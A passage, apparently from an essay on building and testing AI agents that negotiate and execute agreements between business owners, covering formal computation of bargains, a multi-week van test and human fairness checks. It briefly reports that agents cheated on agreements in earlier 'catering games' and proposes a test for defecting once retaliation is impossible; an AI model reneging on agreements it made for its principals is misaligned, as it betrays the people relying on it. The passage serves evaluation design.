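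An agent that fails when given explicit figures shouldn't calculate the bargain in prose. Levine and colleagues suggest combining language models with programs that represent people's interests formally and compute the bargain. The language model would turn the owners' statements into figures, and an ordinary program would apply the specification. Sajja and colleagues used a model to translate finished contracts into a structured form, and found no errors when they checked the results by hand. The main terms were explicit in those contracts, but most owners won't describe their utilities so clearly.

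The agent also has to carry out the agreement it calculated. A suitable test would run the van agreement for several weeks, tell the agent when the last delivery is, and see whether it still sends the van when the other firm can no longer retaliate. Testing only the calculation would miss the kind of cheating that was so common in the catering games.

Finally, the designer should show the resulting terms to people like the owners. Half could take A's position and half B's, with real money depending on the hours. Each would say whether the agreement was acceptable and what they would have preferred, and some should answer before learning their position. If A's side accepts 50 hours beforehand but rejects it afterwards, the specification probably seems fair, but powerful owners will be hard to keep in the agreement. If both sides reject it beforehand, the designer should change the specification,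 even if the agent is computing the agreement perfectly.
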